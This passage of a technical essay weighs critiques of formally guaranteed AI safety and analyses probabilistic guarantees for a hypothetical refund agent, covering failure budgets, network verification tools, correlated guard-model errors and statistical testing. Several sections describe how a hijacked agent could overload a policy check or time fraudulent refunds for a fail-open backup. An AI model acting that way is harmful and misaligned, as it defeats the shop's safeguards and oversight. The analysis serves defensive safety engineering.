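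*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of that approach, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that our models of the world aren't accurate enough to turn proofs into strong guarantees about physical outcomes. For example, engineers formally checked the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software, but this proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software.

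Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound. Dickson replies that this would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. By comparison, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson adds that even with a valid proof, a buyer would struggle to confirm that their machine is the one the proof describes.

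In a reply to Dickson, Agustín Martínez Suñe points out that the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This corrects an overstatement in Dickson's essay but doesn't answer the main objection, because a probability calculated from a poor model of the world is no more reliable than the model.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives a stronger reply, which is that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify whatever already exists. He focuses on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that limits what an AI system can run. Another participant in the discussion objected that proving a program behaves as intended is very different from proving that it can't damage some other system. The second proof would need a description of every way other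 systems can break.

Every guarantee rests on assumptions, and monitoring a system while it runs, as Envoy does by counting unchecked requests, can reveal when one of them stops being true. I am therefore not convinced by one commenter on the later defence, who also argued that planning to monitor a system would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed.

Events since then have supported the advocates on proofs. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and AI systems have since written machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries. But Dickson had largely conceded that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would soon help with modelling the world, and much less progress has been reported there. In early 2025, one defender of the approach agreed that it had no compelling demonstrations yet, and pointed to projects funded by the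 British research agency ARIA as the coming test.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another co-author, suggests a way to avoid verifying large networks directly. The method works out which algorithm a trained network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary code and proves the code correct in Dafny. In the talk's example, the network had learned to add numbers, and the proof covers all numbers, not just those in the training data. If this worked for a guard model, the guard would no longer be a learned component. But the proof requires an exact definition of what the code should do, and fraud, unlike addition, has no such definition.

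Casper and Mindermann's report, whose steering committee includes Tegmark and two other co-authors of the 2024 proposal, takes a broader approach. It lists verification as a research topic, and its ten principles for managing agents include least privilege, monitoring during operation and human oversight.

The two sides disagree less about deployments like the shop's. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Verifying constraints A and B requires an accurate description of gateways, rules and records, which engineers can write and compare with the running system. The two sides disagree about whether the shop could also prove that no customer is lying.

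## Can the guarantee be given as a probability?

A failure budget treats every scenario within it alike. With a budget of two, a verifier objects just as strongly to a double failure that happens once in a thousand years as to one that happens every week. The shop might reasonably prefer a different promise, that violations are possible less than some small share $p$ of the time:

$$\forall M:\quad \Pr_F\big[(M \parallel D_F) \not\models \varphi\big] \le p$$

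Only the failures $F$ have probabilities here. The agent's model $M$ can still be any program, because nobody can justify a probability for what an untrusted model will do.

### The refund agent's odds

In the version of the refund agent whose backup gateway consults the policy check but fails open, an unchecked refund can go out only when the main gateway and the check are down and the other three components are up. If each component is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of this scenario is

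$$0.001^2 \times 0.999^3 \approx 0.000001$$

or about 31 seconds a year. Most of the reassurance comes from the word "independently". Suppose a shared fault, such as a failed machine, takes down both the main gateway and the check 0.01% of the time. This fault is ten times rarer than the failure of any one component, but it makes the bad scenario about a hundred times as common.

| Assumption | Share of the time an unchecked refund can go out | Time per year |
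|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 0.0001% | 31 seconds |
| A shared fault also takes down the main gateway and the check | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| The agent can overload the check whenever it likes | 0.1% | 8.7 hours |

In the last row, the agent needs only the main gateway to be down, because it can cause the second failure itself.

These figures are long-run averages. If each outage lasts an hour, an average of 31 seconds a year means one outage roughly every 115 years. The shop would probably never see one, so it couldn't check the figure against experience.

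A proof with a failure budget also puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Constraint B holds under any one failure. If failures are independent, two or more of the five components are down for about five minutes a year, so violations are possible for at most about that long, even if nobody works out which double failures are harmful. The same calculation shows when a budget is too small. If 40 components are each down 5% of the time, more than two are down about a third of the time, and a proof with $k = 2$ doesn't cover that time.

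### Computing the odds for a network

Adding up scenarios by hand works for five components. For larger systems, *Scalable Verification of Probabilistic Networks* (Smolka, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents McNetKAT, a tool that analyses networks described in ProbNetKAT, a programming language that can represent random link failures and random routing choices.

Their first example has three switches. Packets enter at switch 1 and leave at switch 2. The naive routing scheme always uses the direct link, while the resilient one goes through switch 3 if the direct link is down. The researchers compare the schemes under three failure models, which cover the two links out of switch 1:

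| Failure model | Packets delivered, naive scheme | Packets delivered, resilient scheme |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 100% | 100% |
| At most one link fails, each with probability 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Each link fails independently with probability 20% | 80% | 96% |

The resilient scheme loses a packet only if both links fail, which has a probability of $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ in the last model. A check that allows at most one link failure would find no packet loss in the resilient scheme, and a check that allows two would reject both schemes. Only the probabilities show how much better the resilient scheme is when both links can fail.

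McNetKAT turns a network into a table that gives the probability of each outcome for each incoming packet. To combine two steps, it multiplies their tables. Loops are harder, since a packet may take any number of steps before it leaves. Suppose a gateway gets a decision from its check 90% of the time, forwards the refund unchecked 1% of the time and tries again the other 9%. The probability that the refund eventually goes out unchecked is

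$$0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.01 + 0.09^2 \times 0.01 + \dots = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.09} \approx 1.1\%$$

For a whole network, a matrix $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and a matrix $R$ holds the probabilities of moving from an unfinished state to a final one. The sum becomes $(I - Q)^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The tool computes this by solving one system of linear equations instead of simulating many packets.

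McNetKAT doesn't record a packet's full route, but an engineer can add a field to record whether the packet has crossed a particular switch. A similar field could record whether a refund has passed the policy check that constraint B requires.

On one machine, the tool took about ten minutes to build a model of a data-centre network of 5,000 switches when no links could fail, and longer when each link failed with probability 1/1,000. On a simpler chain-shaped network with unreliable links, it handled 2,048 switches in under ten seconds and more than 65,000 in about 50 minutes on one processor core. Bayonet, an earlier and more general tool, took 25 minutes for 32 switches of the same chain.

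Smolka and colleagues also studied three versions of a routing scheme for data centres called F10. The simplest guarantees delivery only when no link fails, the second tolerates two failures and the third tolerates three. When up to four links can fail, none of them guarantees delivery, so a yes-or-no check gives the same answer for all three. McNetKAT still showed that each version delivers packets with a higher probability than the one before.

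### Limits on the worst route

Suárez Acevedo, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted NetKAT*, put a limit on the worst route instead of averaging over routes. Each node in the network has a failure rate, and two rates along a route combine as

$$r_1 + r_2 - r_1 r_2$$

When traffic could take several routes, the method keeps the highest rate. It can determine whether the rate stays under a limit on every possible route, even if loops make the number of routes infinite, and gives a counterexample if it doesn't.

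The case study uses the layout of Abilene, an American research network. An operator sends traffic from the San Francisco Bay Area to New York through a series of tunnels, which are preset routes, and wants every combination of tunnels to fail at most 10% of the time. The method finds a combination with a failure rate of 10.3%. In this combination, traffic reaches Kansas City through Houston, and the next tunnel sends it back through Houston. After the operator changes Kansas City's rule for this traffic, every combination meets the limit.

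The formula counts Houston's failure rate twice. This is correct if Houston loses packets at random, but it overstates the chance of failure if Houston stays up or down for hours at a time, because a packet that got through once would almost certainly get through again. Suárez Acevedo and colleagues leave a practical implementation to future work.

When an agent can choose between routes, it makes sense to use the probability for the worst route. Averaging would require knowing how likely the agent is to make each choice, and a hijacked agent would pick the route with the least reliable safeguard every time.

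### Two guards with the same blind spots

Suppose the shop adds a guard model that misses 2% of fraudulent refunds. A second guard with the same miss rate reduces this to $0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.04\%$ only if the two make their mistakes independently. If both guards are copies of the same model and miss the same refunds, together they still miss 2%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between. When both guards have the same miss rate $p$ and their mistakes have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both miss is

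$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If one guard is better than the other, the two can't both miss more often than the better one does alone. For two guards that each miss 2%, the formula gives:

| Correlation between the guards' mistakes | Fraudulent refunds that both miss, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.26 | 55 |
| 0.36 | 75 |
| 1 | 200 |

The two middle values are average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured between pairs of models judging whether the same statements were true. They used classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The average was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If guards behave similarly, a second guard helps, but more than ten times as much fraud gets through as predicted by the calculation that assumes independence.

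Using models from different families had little effect on shared errors in that study. Pairs of models both accepted the same false statement 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another kind of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Those models erred far more than 2% of the time, so much of the overlap would have occurred by chance. For accurate guards, nearly all of the overlap comes from correlation, so choosing different families may matter more.

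Larger groups have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

The formula for two guards doesn't extend to three. Suppose three guards each miss half of all fraud, and any two of them make mistakes independently. All three could still miss together a quarter of the time, or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed together on 5.2% of the questions, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations gave about 2%. The 5.2% rests on only 17 questions, so the gap is uncertain, but the shop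 should count joint misses directly instead of calculating them from pairs.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Where no formula gives a miss rate, the shop can test. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no miss in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

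Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that didn't appear in a clinical trial, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. With no misses in 3,000 trials, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. One miss would raise the limit to about 0.16%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the shop would need about three million trials without a miss.

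Small tests are therefore weak evidence that a failure rate is low. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) examines the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten approved actions without a problem. Ten clean approvals are compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the shop generates 3,000 test conversations from 30 templates, and the guard treats all conversations from one template alike, the shop has run only 30 independent trials, and the limit is nearly 10%. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found, for a nuclear plant's safety system, that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic.

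Lastly, each kind of input must be as common in the test as it is in real use. Wang's ZeroGate wrongly allowed none of 1,360 test inputs, which gives an upper limit of 0.282% on the rate of such errors. Wang cautions that this limit doesn't apply to deployment. Wang chose the inputs to check particular rules rather than sampling them from what real agents send.

Even a valid limit can be too weak for a system that handles many queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimate each test query's probability of producing a bad answer, even if it hasn't produced one, and extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of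 the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. This method helps with scale, but it assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same source.

### When someone chooses the inputs

That assumption fails when a fraudster can choose what to send. Suppose the guard misses 0.1% of the ways to word a false claim. By the same calculation as for the test, a fraudster who can try 3,000 random wordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A fraudster who learns from each refusal will need fewer attempts.

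An average can also hide a high miss rate for one kind of input. Suppose 95% of the fraud in the test is of a common kind, of which the guard misses 1%, and the rest is of a rare kind, of which it misses 21%. The average is 2%. If fraudsters discover the rare kind and all switch to it, the guard misses 21%, even though it hasn't changed. Such differences are realistic. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a set of guard models averaged 0.715 out of 1 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresented identity on one group of tests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that one guard's miss rate rose from 3% to 19% when a different adversary chose the inputs.

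An agent may also send different requests during an outage than at other times. A hijacked agent could notice error messages from the main gateway and save its fraudulent refunds until the backup takes over. An honest agent might reword or split a refund that keeps failing. The shop would ignore these changes if it multiplied the one-in-a-million scenario by the guard's 2% miss rate and concluded that fraud gets past both safeguards two times in a hundred million.

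Ordinary testing would almost never reveal this. If the shop runs 3,000 trials at random times, the chance that any of them falls within the bad scenario is about 0.3%. To learn how the agent and the guard behave during an outage, the shop has to cause one and test them then.

### Choosing between a probability and a budget

A probability is most useful when failures have physical or accidental causes, operators have measured how often they occur, and nobody benefits from choosing when they happen. Designers can then use it to rank designs that all fail the same yes-or-no check, or to identify which shared fault to remove first.

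A calculated probability is misleading when it is smaller than the risk from possible errors in the system's description. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shop has misread the backup's settings and that the backup skips the policy check. Unchecked refunds could then go out whenever the main gateway is down, which is 0.1% of the time. This possibility alone contributes $0.01 \times 0.001$, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the shop's calculated figure. Refining the one-in-a-million estimate would be wasted effort until somebody checks the setting.

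A failure budget does not require failure rates, and its result holds regardless of when the failures happen, even if an attacker chooses the timing. However, it provides no protection once failures exceed the budget, and an attacker who can cause failures may exceed it on purpose.

For the refund agent, the probabilities are more useful for estimating how much downtime a safer design would add than for measuring safety. With independent failures, refunds already stop for about 26 hours a year, mostly because the check, the approval queue or the payment service is down. Setting the backup to fail closed would add 31 seconds a year, or 53 minutes with the shared fault. Constraint B would then hold in all 32 scenarios, so the shop would no longer need to know how likely the scenario that violates it is.
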